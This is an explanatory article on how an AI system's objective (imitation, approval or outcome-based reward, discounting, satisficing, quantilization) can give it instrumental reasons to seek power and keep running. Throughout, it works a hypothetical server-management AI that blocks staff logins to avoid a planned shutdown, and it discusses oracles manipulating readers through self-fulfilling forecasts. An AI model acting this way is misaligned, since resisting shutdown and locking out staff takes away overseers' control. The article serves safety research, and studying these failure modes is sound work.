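# How an AI system's objective function can make it a long-horizon instrumental agent

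## Objectives, rewards and instrumental goals

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does, and designers train or instruct the system to maximize that number. Objectives differ in what they count and how far ahead they count it. A program that labels photographs is scored on one photograph at a time, whereas a program that manages an investment fund over ten years does well only if its early choices leave it able to act later. Since the 2000s, some researchers have argued that long-term objectives give a system reasons to protect its own operation, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, even though nobody asked it to. Others think the argument proves much less than it seems to. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the objective is and whether the finished system pursues it.

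Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of the servers that run its website and hold its data. The system reads logs and alerts, and it can issue the commands that a human operator would otherwise type, such as those to restart a stuck program or rent another server.

### How training uses an objective

When the number measures error, so that lower is better, researchers call it a loss. If the system has to predict the operator's next command, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the command the operator actually typed. This loss is about 2.3 if the probability was 10 per cent and about 0.1 if it was 90 per cent.

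The system is usually a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program sets them by gradient descent. It works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on new examples. If the operator restarted the database and the network had assigned that a low probability, the step slightly raises the probability it assigns to a restart when it is next given a similar log.

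Prediction needs a record of right answers. Where no such record exists, designers often use reinforcement learning: the system acts and receives a number, the reward, for each step or for a whole run. An hour in which the website responds might earn a reward of 1, and an hour of outage 0. The rule that maps what the system observes to what it does is its policy. "If the disk is nearly full, delete the oldest logs" could be a fragment of one, though in a neural network the rule lies spread across the parameters and nobody writes it down. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the standard problem: find the policy that maximises

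E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is the action, R is the reward function, T is the last step, and E is the average over possible random outcomes.

The sum inside the brackets is the return. A day with 23 good hours and one outage has a return of 23. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up the rewards, after which the environment resets to a standard starting state (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For the server system, an episode could be one simulated day from midnight to midnight. Some tasks have no natural end, so the sum may grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the current step's reward, and a system trained this way is called myopic.

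Gradient descent adjusts the parameters here too, but there is no right answer to compare the output against. In the simplest methods, the training program makes actions from high-return episodes more probable and actions from low-return episodes less probable. If the simulated days on which the system moved the database before a storm turned out well, it will move the database more often. The reward affects the system's behavior by changing its parameters. Once the company deploys the finished network, there may be no reward signal, and the network keeps following the policy it learned in training.

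### Four things that people call the goal

Murphy's overview describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward. This is a harmless way to pose a mathematical problem, but as a description of a finished system it conflates several things that can differ.

Designers usually want more than they spell out. The company wants customers to be able to use the website, at a sensible cost, with its own staff able to step in whenever they like. The written objective might be only the share of automatic test requests that the servers answer. That is easy to measure and mostly matches what the company wants, but it leaves out cost and the staff's ability to step in. Omohundro illustrates this gap in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of his conference talk on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), one of the two papers behind most of this debate. In his example, a chess robot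 keeps a register of the games it has won. If its objective is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it does best by editing the register and no longer playing chess.

The learned goal is what the trained system steers towards, and it can also differ from the written objective. Suppose that throughout training, a green light on the control panel came on exactly when a request was answered. A network that steers towards the green light would have earned the same rewards as one that steers towards answered requests, so gradient descent would not have favoured either. The two networks would behave differently only when the light broke. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) finds that the literature attributes troublesome goals mainly to faulty specification of the objective and gaps in generalisation. Faulty specification creates a mismatch between the designer's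 wishes and the written objective, while poor generalisation creates one between the written objective and the learned goal.

A goal can also be given in a prompt, as when a company instructs a general language model to keep its shop online over the weekend. The prompt changes none of the model's parameters. It is an input to a policy already fixed by training, and that training determines how firmly the model pursues the goal and what it will refuse to do along the way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the arguments for instrumental convergence, gives an example using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Thorstad asked the model to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It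 refused, saying that its aim would be to end suffering and save lives. So a model may not pursue a prompted goal literally. But this was one conversation about a hypothetical, in which the model had no real task to carry out, and what a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it would act over a long task.

A system can also fail when nothing is wrong with its goal. In the Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a program that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it misjudges a share price. He counts behaviour as misaligned only when the problem comes from the system's objectives. He admits that he has no rigorous test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. It would often be hard to do so with the server system, because a needless restart might come from a mistake about the logs or from a goal that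 the company never intended.

### Final goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. For the server system, uptime might be a final goal and free disk space an instrumental one. Calling something a goal doesn't imply that the agent has feelings about it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the other founding paper, Bostrom (2012) compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which many people do for the sake of other things, though nobody has a psychological drive to do it.

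Omohundro and Bostrom both hold that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue much the same instrumental goals. In Omohundro's talk, a chess robot resists being switched off because its objective counts only chess, and it can't play once it is off. It tries to gain computing power and energy because more of either would help it play better. It also protects its objective from change. Omohundro compares it to an agent that loves books. Judged by that agent's current goal, being tampered with so that it wanted to burn books would be about the worst thing that could happen to it. He calls these behaviors drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

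Bostrom makes the more careful claim that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He uses odd final goals as examples, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi forever, to show that the content of the goal hardly matters. He adds better reasoning and better technology to the list of self-preservation, resources and an unchanged goal. He ranks an unchanged goal above survival for software, because software can copy itself. If the server system expects an exact copy to take over with the same goal, losing the original would do little to hinder that goal.

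Each of these means has exceptions. An agent might alter its own goals to make a promise credible to a rival, or drop part of them if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Gathering resources also uses resources, and Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or faces equally strong competitors.

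### What the argument depends on

Omohundro claimed to be describing advanced AI "of any design", and much of the criticism has focused on that breadth. His talk does cover architectures from neural networks to theorem provers, but it begins by defining an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. His claim therefore allows any architecture but assumes a particular kind of goal. Bostrom states a condition on the goal explicitly when he bases his case for self-preservation on a final goal "that extends some way into the future". His argument therefore gives an agent no reason to preserve itself after answering if its goal is complete once it gives the answer.

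*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because being off means playing no chess, and complains that clever people keep resisting this simple inference. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, counters that a chess program searches among moves and its goal has meaning only inside that space, so it makes no sense to think that more computing power would lead it to step outside and defend its plug. The two sides probably have different machines in mind. An ordinary chess engine scores positions on a board, and "switched off" is not a position. A robot could have a reason to stay on if its objective counts the games it will win over the coming years and it can represent its own plug.

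The argument can still apply to a system with a modest target. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that there are 32 and that all meet the specification by checking them repeatedly and with better instruments. If further checking carries no penalty and no other action scores higher, the agent never has a reason to stop.

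For goals that do need time, part of the claim is nearly a matter of logic. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that if a goal requires an agent to operate for some period, shutting it down before that period ends lowers attainment of the goal by definition. The paper offers this partly in answer to the philosopher Gallow, who argues that agents with randomly chosen desires would only be biased towards the supposedly universal means, not guaranteed to pursue them. Formal work defines such biases exactly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, examines which options an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose. The argument from lower attainment still needs a further premise, that the agent treats the shortfall as a loss when it decides what to do.

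Thorstad criticizes the step from having a reason to do something to doing it. He splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would still not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans have no single utility function and the texts that language models learn from contain a great variety of values. This objection has some force for a language model with an instruction in its prompt, but less for a network that a company trains from scratch only on uptime, which has no obvious source of competing values.

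Carlsmith, who is on the whole sympathetic to the thesis, treats it as an empirical claim about systems that plan and understand how power would help them. In his example, which is close to the server case, a system runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objective, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, leaving town B dark. This is harmful, but the system would be seeking power only if it did something like break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist engineers who tried to take the grid away from it. A bad objective can therefore do damage without producing an agent that defends its position. For such an agent to appear, something more specific has to be true of the objective or the system.

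### Three ways to train the server system

The company could train its system in at least three ways. It could collect years of logs, train the network to predict the operator's next command using the logarithmic loss described above, and then run the command to which the network assigns the highest probability. It could instead have the network propose a command and an experienced engineer score it from 0 to 1 before it runs, with the score for that one command as the whole reward. Or it could build a simulator and give a reward of 1 for each hour the website responds, added up over a year (8,760 hours).

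In routine work, the three systems behave the same way. If a program hangs, each of them restarts it. Now suppose the systems find a message in the logs that the staff will switch the AI system off for a week in March and look after the servers by hand, and that they expect a few more outages than usual. The message matters differently to each objective, because one depends on the operator's next command, another on what the engineer will approve, and the third on the number of good hours left in the year. Which of these objectives turns the system into an agent that must keep intervening, and why?

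## What the objective scores: predictions, actions or outcomes

A week without the AI system would lower the score of only one of the three server systems, the one trained on uptime. If the staff, working by hand, allowed five hours of downtime that the system would have prevented, its return would fall by five. The loss of the network that predicts the operator's next command wouldn't change, because it compares a prediction with a command that the operator has already typed. The week also wouldn't affect the reward of the network that the engineer scores, which is only her opinion of the command it proposes now. She would be very unlikely to give a high score to a command that disables the off switch.

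Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it evaluates an agent by outcomes, and deontological if it evaluates the agent's actions directly. Plainer names are outcome-based and action-based. In their formal model, the reward function takes an outcome as input, but not the action that led to it. An hour of uptime therefore gets the same reward whether the system repaired a fault or locked out staff about to switch it off. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed outcome-based objective causes a catastrophe.

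They class imitation as action-based because it compares what the system does with what a person did. The engineer's approval is also action-based if she scores a command before seeing its result. Her score reflects the consequences she expects, so she'll mark down a command she thinks will crash the database, but a crash she doesn't foresee won't lower the score. If the same engineer instead waits until evening and scores the command by how the day went, the objective is outcome-based.

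Chatbots are harder to classify. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Marklund and colleagues count this as outcome-based because the learned reward function scores a whole sequence of observations. That classification fits when a rater judges a long conversation, since an early reply can be rewarded for what the user writes later. It fits less well when the rater sees a single reply, because she scores only text the model wrote and not what a reader might do with it afterwards.

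### Two gradients side by side

The clearest way to see the difference is to look at what training does to the parameters. Large language models begin with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The developers take a body of existing text with tokens x₁, x₂, … , x_T and minimise

L(θ) = −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, … , x_T₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and p is the probability the network assigns to each token given the ones before it. The tokens to the right of each bar come from the text, so the network's prediction of the fifth token never becomes part of the context for the sixth.

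The same formula works for a log of commands. Suppose the operator ignored a warning at 14:00 and the database failed at 16:00. The next ten commands were hurried and hard to predict, and the network's loss on each is 2.3, or 23 in all. If the operator had restarted the database at 14:00, it would not have failed, and the network's loss on each of ten routine commands would have been 0.1. But a network that predicts a restart at 14:00 still has a loss of 23 on the hurried commands, because the log contains them whatever the network predicts. It also has a higher loss at 14:00, because it gave a high probability to a command that the operator didn't type.

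In reinforcement learning the network's own actions produce the data. Policy-gradient methods, a common family, change the parameters in proportion to

∇log π(a₀ | s₀) × (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T) + ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) × (r₁ + … + r_T) + …

Here, π is the policy and r is the reward at each step. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more probable in state s. The bracket after it is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode.

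At 14:00 in the simulator, the network has ten hours left until midnight. In the runs where it restarts the database, all ten hours are good, so that action gets a weight of 10. In the runs where it does nothing, six of the hours are outages, so doing nothing gets a weight of 4. Training programs usually subtract the average weight before updating the network. If the two actions are equally common, the average is 7 and the weights become +3 and −3, so the restart becomes more probable because of what happened after 16:00. The calculation doesn't include how the good hours came about, so if the network blocked a staff login at 14:00 in some runs and more good hours than average followed, blocking logins would become more probable too.

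Both formulas move the parameters along ∇log p, but in prediction training the action comes from the record and its weight is always 1. Approval training lies between the two. The network chooses the action, and the weight is the engineer's score for that one command, provided the program doesn't add up scores across commands. If it does, a command can get credit for raising her later scores.

### Consequence-blindness

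*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term *consequence-blindness* for choosing actions without regard to their effects on the future. The post argues that next-token training has this property in theory, because the training text already exists and the network's outputs cannot change it. A consequence-blind system has no instrumental reason to pursue computing power, survival or a false show of good behaviour, because these are useful to an agent only through their later effects.

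A network with this property can still use foresight. It predicts the next move in a recorded chess game better if it works out how the opponent could reply several moves later. Likewise, the server network may have to anticipate tonight's traffic to predict the operator's command at noon, because the operator rents an extra machine then to handle that traffic.

Next-token training also rewards a network for computations that help it predict later tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the results of computations at one token remain available at later tokens, so the gradient of a later loss also adjusts the earlier computations to make them more useful. For example, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites research on factual recall which found that when a model processes "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving the tower's location immediately, although the next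 word is almost certainly "is". A network with limited capacity may even give up some accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a hard one. Later losses can reward a network for preparing to predict later tokens, but not for changing which tokens come.

The post also describes an informal experiment in which its author and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, trained four ordinary transformers and four with this backward path blocked. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking the path reduced performance only slightly in the smallest models and more in larger ones. The researchers published no figures and describe the work as preliminary, but the pattern suggests that larger models rely more on preparing ahead.

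Even if training does not reward a network for the consequences of its predictions, the network could still value computing power for its own sake. Training would not by itself remove that preference if the network predicted the training text equally well. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, a forum post on language models as predictors, offers a partial answer. Predictive training scores a network on trillions of tokens, and each one narrows the range of goals that would fit the data. A single reward at the end of a simulated day constrains those goals much less. The post acknowledges that the constraint weakens for inputs unlike those in training.

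### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Many useful forecasts affect the outcomes they predict, so the case for prediction, which assumes that the output has no effect on the data, does not hold for them. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the research on such cases, starts with the economist Oskar Morgenstern's view that an economic forecast published with authority causes economic activity and so undermines itself. Traffic forecasts can also undermine themselves when drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be full. Other forecasts bring about what they predict. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), the house prices predicted by the property website Zillow directly affect sale prices.

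Three scholars later replied to Morgenstern that an accurate forecast can still exist. Let g(p) be the true probability of an event when the published forecast is p. If g is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = p at some point from 0 to 1, and there the forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it.

There may be several such points, however. Suppose the company's network publishes the probability of an outage each evening on a page that customers read. When the figure is below one half, customers behave normally and the site fails on 10 per cent of evenings. When it is above one half, they rush to order before the site goes down, and the rush brings it down on 98 per cent of evenings. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 98 per cent are then both accurate, but under the logarithmic loss, always publishing 10 per cent gives an average loss of about 0.33 per evening, while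 always publishing 98 per cent gives about 0.10, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

Whether training pushes the network towards the alarming forecast depends on where the data come from. If the company trains it on last year's evenings, before the page existed, the network cannot achieve the lower loss at 98 per cent. If the company retrains it each month on the latest evenings, it enters the cycle that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes, in which developers optimise a model, its deployment shifts the data, and they optimise again. A network that starts by publishing 30 per cent will settle at 10, and one that starts at 60 will settle at 98, but no step in the cycle compares the two results. If the company instead runs several versions on the live page and keeps the one with the lowest loss, it will keep the one whose forecasts crash the website.

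In that last case the network still only makes predictions, yet the company has selected it for its effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI, raises the same concern on a larger scale, warning that a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. It adds that even a system that only tries to be correct may in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Checking the forecasts for accuracy won't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of calibration, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable.

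A later paper on the same predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), therefore requires that no real-world effect of a prediction influence which predictor the developers end up with. This rules out reinforcement learning on results. It also rules out choosing between saved copies of the network by their errors after deployment, which is how the company picked its forecaster. The predictor may still answer questions about its own influence. For example, it could separately estimate the chance of an outage if the page showed 10 per cent and if it showed 98 per cent. Each question has one answer that doesn't depend on what the predictor says, so the predictor has no self-fulfilling predictions to choose between. The paper leaves open whether training could produce dangerous predictors before it produces an accurate one.

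Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, had studied the problem for oracles, AI systems restricted to answering questions. They conclude that most designs would give an oracle a motive to manipulate people through its answers. One of their two alternatives limits how much information an answer can carry. In the other, the oracle answers as if nobody will read the answer. The company could arrange this by leaving the page blank on a few random evenings and scoring only the forecasts it withheld. Customers behave normally on those evenings, so the average penalty would be about 3.5 for a forecast of 98 per cent and only 0.33 for a forecast of 10 per cent. The answer is less useful, however, because it describes a world in which nobody saw it, as noted in *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles.

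Training may not determine which kind of predictor emerges. When nobody reads the forecasts, a network that reports what would happen without its influence gives the same answers, and earns the same loss, as one that looks for a forecast that will come true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, another forum post, argues that an oracle indifferent to every influence of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. That claim is hard to test because the two networks would give different answers only after someone published their forecasts.

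### Copying people who have goals

Operators have goals of their own, and their logs record what they do to reach them, such as freeing disk space before they need it, renewing their passwords and asking for bigger budgets. A good imitator will do these things too. If the logs include an operator who locked his colleagues out after learning of his dismissal, the imitator will give some probability to doing the same when its input includes the staff's plan to switch it off. Consequence-blind training therefore doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour, because the system it produces can imitate people who seek power.

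An AI trained to copy operators who pursue a goal differs from one rewarded for achieving that goal. The imitator takes precautions as often as the operators did and goes no further than they did. If most of them responded to planned maintenance by writing handover notes, it will usually do the same, even if a cleverer action would have prevented five hours of downtime. As it becomes more capable, it matches the operators more closely, whereas a more capable system rewarded for uptime finds actions that no operator would have taken.

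Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, build a broader argument on this. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and training penalises poor imitations. The argument's weak point is that nobody has had such power, so there is no record of what people would do with it. A system running as a million copies might also face situations that no human has faced.

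Cohen and Hutter answer some objections that goal-seeking could arise inside the imitator. One, which they trace to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to compute next. According to this objection, the part of the network that makes those decisions has a goal, and controlling the world's computers would serve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected a computation that ends when the network outputs its prediction. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing else is simpler and fits all its experience, so they argue that it would have no reason to seek influence outside that computation. This argument relies on simplicity, so it makes the scenario unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

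Another objection is that a network can't simulate human planning without containing a planner, and that the planner will find that power is useful. They reply that a predictor of people needs the human kind of planning, which is a bit lazy and settles for a decent result. They add that a plan inside a simulation isn't yet an action. A planning routine might work out which emails would get a factory to build more computers, but the factory won't build them unless something sends the emails. This second point is weaker for a system like the server imitator, because the company has connected its outputs to a command line, so any plan that reaches the output will run. The imitator's safety then depends on how closely the plans it copies resemble those of ordinary operators.

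That resemblance may fade during use. Once the imitator is running the servers, its commands change the logs it reads next, and after a day of slightly odd commands those logs may look unlike any a human operator produced. Prediction training never scored it on logs like these, so it was not taught to recover. If the company later trains on the new logs, the assumption behind consequence-blindness also fails, because the data now depend partly on the network's earlier outputs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes this as a serious gap, since it is unclear what a model should output when it is predicting itself.

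### Why developers reward outcomes all the same

An agent trained by imitation is limited by the skill of the people it copies. Training on approval can go somewhat further, because the engineer may recognise a good command that she wouldn't have thought of, but the command still has to look good to her in advance. A reward for uptime has neither limit, because the company can count good hours without knowing how to produce them, and training will reinforce whatever works. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a designer who could reward an agent for finding a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They say the promise of superintelligence lies in its ability to do what humans don't know how to do, and that this relies on outcome-based objectives.

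A system rewarded for outcomes can find good actions that human experts would mark as mistakes. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo first to predict the moves of human players and then by rewarding it for winning games. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win. Outcomes can also be much easier to score than actions. A script can check every minute whether a website responds, whereas an engineer scoring the system's actions has to read each command and think about it.

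In practice developers combine the objectives. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that training holds close to a purely predictive "base policy". The objective in such training has roughly the form

expected reward − β × (distance from the base policy)

The distance measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the predictor's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. In the server case, the company could start with the imitator and then reward it for uptime. Suppose that blocking the staff's login would gain five hours of uptime, and that the imitator would do it once in a million similar situations. With the usual measure of distance, a policy that always blocks the login incurs a penalty of β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. If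 β is 1, the penalty exceeds the gain and blocking stays rare. If β is 0.1, the penalty is only about 1.4, so blocking the login raises the score.

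## How long an objective keeps a system acting

If the system blocks the staff's login today, it gains nothing until the week in March when they plan to switch it off. The five extra hours of uptime it gains then matter only if its objective still depends on what happens in March. Some objectives are complete long before then, while others are never complete.

### Completing, maintaining and accumulating

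"Restart the database" is a completable objective. The system scores 1 when the database comes back up, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. "Keep the database running" is a maintained objective, because the score depends on a condition holding throughout some period. "Maximise total uptime" and "maximise profit" are accumulating objectives, because each additional hour of uptime or profitable sale raises the score, however high the score already is.

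A maintained objective requires repeated action because things break. Suppose a database has a 2 per cent chance each day of developing a fault that only the AI system can repair. If the system restarts the database and then does nothing, the database has a 55 per cent chance of running for a month without a fault and less than a 0.1 per cent chance of running for a year. To keep the database running all year, the system has to repair about seven faults, so it needs its login, computing power and permission to run commands throughout the year, rather than for the few minutes a restart takes.

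Maintained objectives have a best possible score. Once the database runs every hour, a spare server is useful only if it makes a failure less likely. Profit has no best score, because the system could always bring in more customers and rent more machines to serve them. Total uptime falls between the two, because the system can earn at most 1 per hour but can always earn more by running for another hour. This gives it a strong reason to keep running and a weaker one to grow. Similarly, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) predicts that an agent trained on an open-ended game will avoid moves that end it.

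### Why a finished task may not end

Even a completable objective can keep a system busy. Bostrom's agent that only had to make 32 paperclips never ran out of ways to check them. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains the problem with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. In the transcript of this talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, the broom's objective is

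U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

This objective can reward overfilling, as one that gave a point for every bucket would, even though the broom can never score more than 1. The broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximises its expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. It keeps fetching water because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, and more water could raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

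The same arithmetic applies to the database. Suppose the server system is 99 per cent sure that its restart worked, and each round of checking, with a repair if it finds a fault, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first round raises the expected score by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so another round always gives a higher expected score than stopping.

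Checking can also take a lot of equipment. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes what he calls "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure to pursue a goal, even one that seems self-limiting. Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal may contain parts that maximise something open-ended, such as the efficient use of memory.

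The argument requires an objective that scores the state of the world rather than one measurement of it. If a script sends one test query after the restart and records a 1 when the database replies, further checks can't change the score. The argument also assumes that the system works out tiny differences in probability for itself. Training on results is unlikely to teach it these differences, because a fault that follows one restart in 10,000 would rarely appear in the simulator.

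Checking takes time away from other work unless the system has nothing else to do. If the system also has to keep the database running, it can't spend the time it uses to recheck yesterday's restart on today's faults. A maintained objective can therefore limit checking in a way that a single finished task does not.

### Accepting a good enough result

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for an acceptable level instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the target as a range of acceptable outcomes and says that the agent acts differently once it reaches this range. The server system could accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. A plain restart would meet that standard, so the system would have no reason to check the restart.

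To stop the checking, designers have to limit the expected score, so that a 99 per cent chance of success is enough. Capping the score itself doesn't work, because the broom's score is already capped at 1 and the broom still keeps checking.

Capping a reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce a useful system. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with agents in a small grid world that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three "needs" that grew over time, and they earned a reward whenever the needs fell. The total reward for reducing needs could never exceed 0.75, the level of need at the start. Reaching the goal earned a separate reward of up to 1. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero. The highest-scoring behaviour still reached the goal on every layout he sampled, but agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning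 algorithm learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the failed runs ended with a nearly random policy, so the result is evidence of how learning can go wrong under a capped reward, not evidence that the cap gave the agents a reason to abandon the task.

A satisficing rule also leaves open which acceptable plan the system picks. One acceptable plan may well be to build a second AI that maximises the score, an objection that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls obvious. The rule could also encourage the system to gamble when it is behind its target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites studies in which animals that expected too little food tended to prefer variable food sources, while those that expected enough tended to prefer reliable ones. Similarly, if the company sets a yearly uptime target and careful maintenance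 can no longer meet it, an untested upgrade that might meet it becomes more attractive, even if it could also take the website down for a week.

### Charging for effort and setting a deadline

Designers can also subtract a penalty for effort from the score. If the penalty is 0.001 for each round of checking, the system does the first round, which gains 0.009, but stops before the second, which would gain only 0.0009. In Metoyer's grid world, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded when the penalty for each use of the reset action was 0.01, but every run succeeded when it was 0.1. A small penalty may therefore not be enough, and the right size depends on how much the system stands to gain.

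Measuring effort is harder outside a grid world. If the company penalises the server system for using computing time, the system can start a program on another machine and have that program do the checking. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests an energy limit that covers everything the AI controls, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what the AI controls. In his slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares defines a "Task" as a goal bounded in space, time, fulfillability and the effort needed to fulfil it. He wants the system's internal optimisation routines to be Tasks as well, which would rule out a hidden part that never stops.

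The company could set a deadline by scoring only whether the database is running at 18:00 today. From then on, the system has nothing left to gain, although it may still use every resource it can get before the deadline. Telling the system to act "as soon as possible" doesn't set a deadline, because it rewards speed without fixing when the result is final. The system might restart the database at once and then keep checking it forever.

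Many practical limits on how long a system acts are set outside its objective. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes software that organises AI agents like the staff of a company. By default, a task goes to a higher-level supervisor after three rounds of review and fails if it runs for more than an hour, and work pauses when spending exceeds a budget. These rules guarantee that every run ends, provided the underlying programs obey the timeout, but they don't change what the agents are trying to achieve. An agent with an accumulating objective could still score higher by getting the hour extended, so the limits work only if it can't or won't do that.

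### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise version of satisficing called quantilization, which MIRI summarised in 2015. The designers start from a base distribution, such as the probability that a human operator would take each action. The system ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks from these at random. Apart from ties at the cut-off, the probability of an action is then

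base probability / q if the action is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the operators to take any given action. The expected harm from a single choice is then at most ten times that of copying them, even if the designers left that harm out of the objective. If an imitator would block the staff's login once in a million similar situations, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000. A system that maximised uptime would block the login every time it gained by doing so. Quantilization also gives some protection against the system building a maximiser, because operators hardly ever build one.

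*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test might pick the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. For the server system, old logs are a reasonable source for ordinary faults but a poor one for situations no operator has faced.

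Quantilization's safety guarantee weakens over long tasks. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and the operators would take each step one time in 100. A system that imitated them would complete the plan with a probability of one in 10 billion. A system that quantilizes separately at every step with q = 0.1 can make each step up to ten times as likely, which raises the probability of completing the plan to as much as one in 100,000. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, also raises doubts about fully general, autonomous tasks, because even actions copied from people could have complex effects much later. If the possible harm is enormous, limiting expected harm to ten times the usual level gives little protection. The theory of power-seeking also still applies to systems that choose randomly, since *Parametrically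 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis.

All these methods reduce performance somewhat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making agents optimise less strongly is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts their planning everywhere, even where better planning would be harmless. Shortening the horizon is more selective, because the system can still optimise fully over a short period.

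### Discounting and the effective horizon

With discounting, the weights γᵏ on rewards k steps ahead add up to

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The discount weights on all future steps sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A system that earns 1 per step forever has the same discounted return as if it earned 1 per step, without discounting, for the length of the effective horizon and then nothing. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and with γ = 0.99 about 37 per cent of the total weight lies more than 100 steps ahead.

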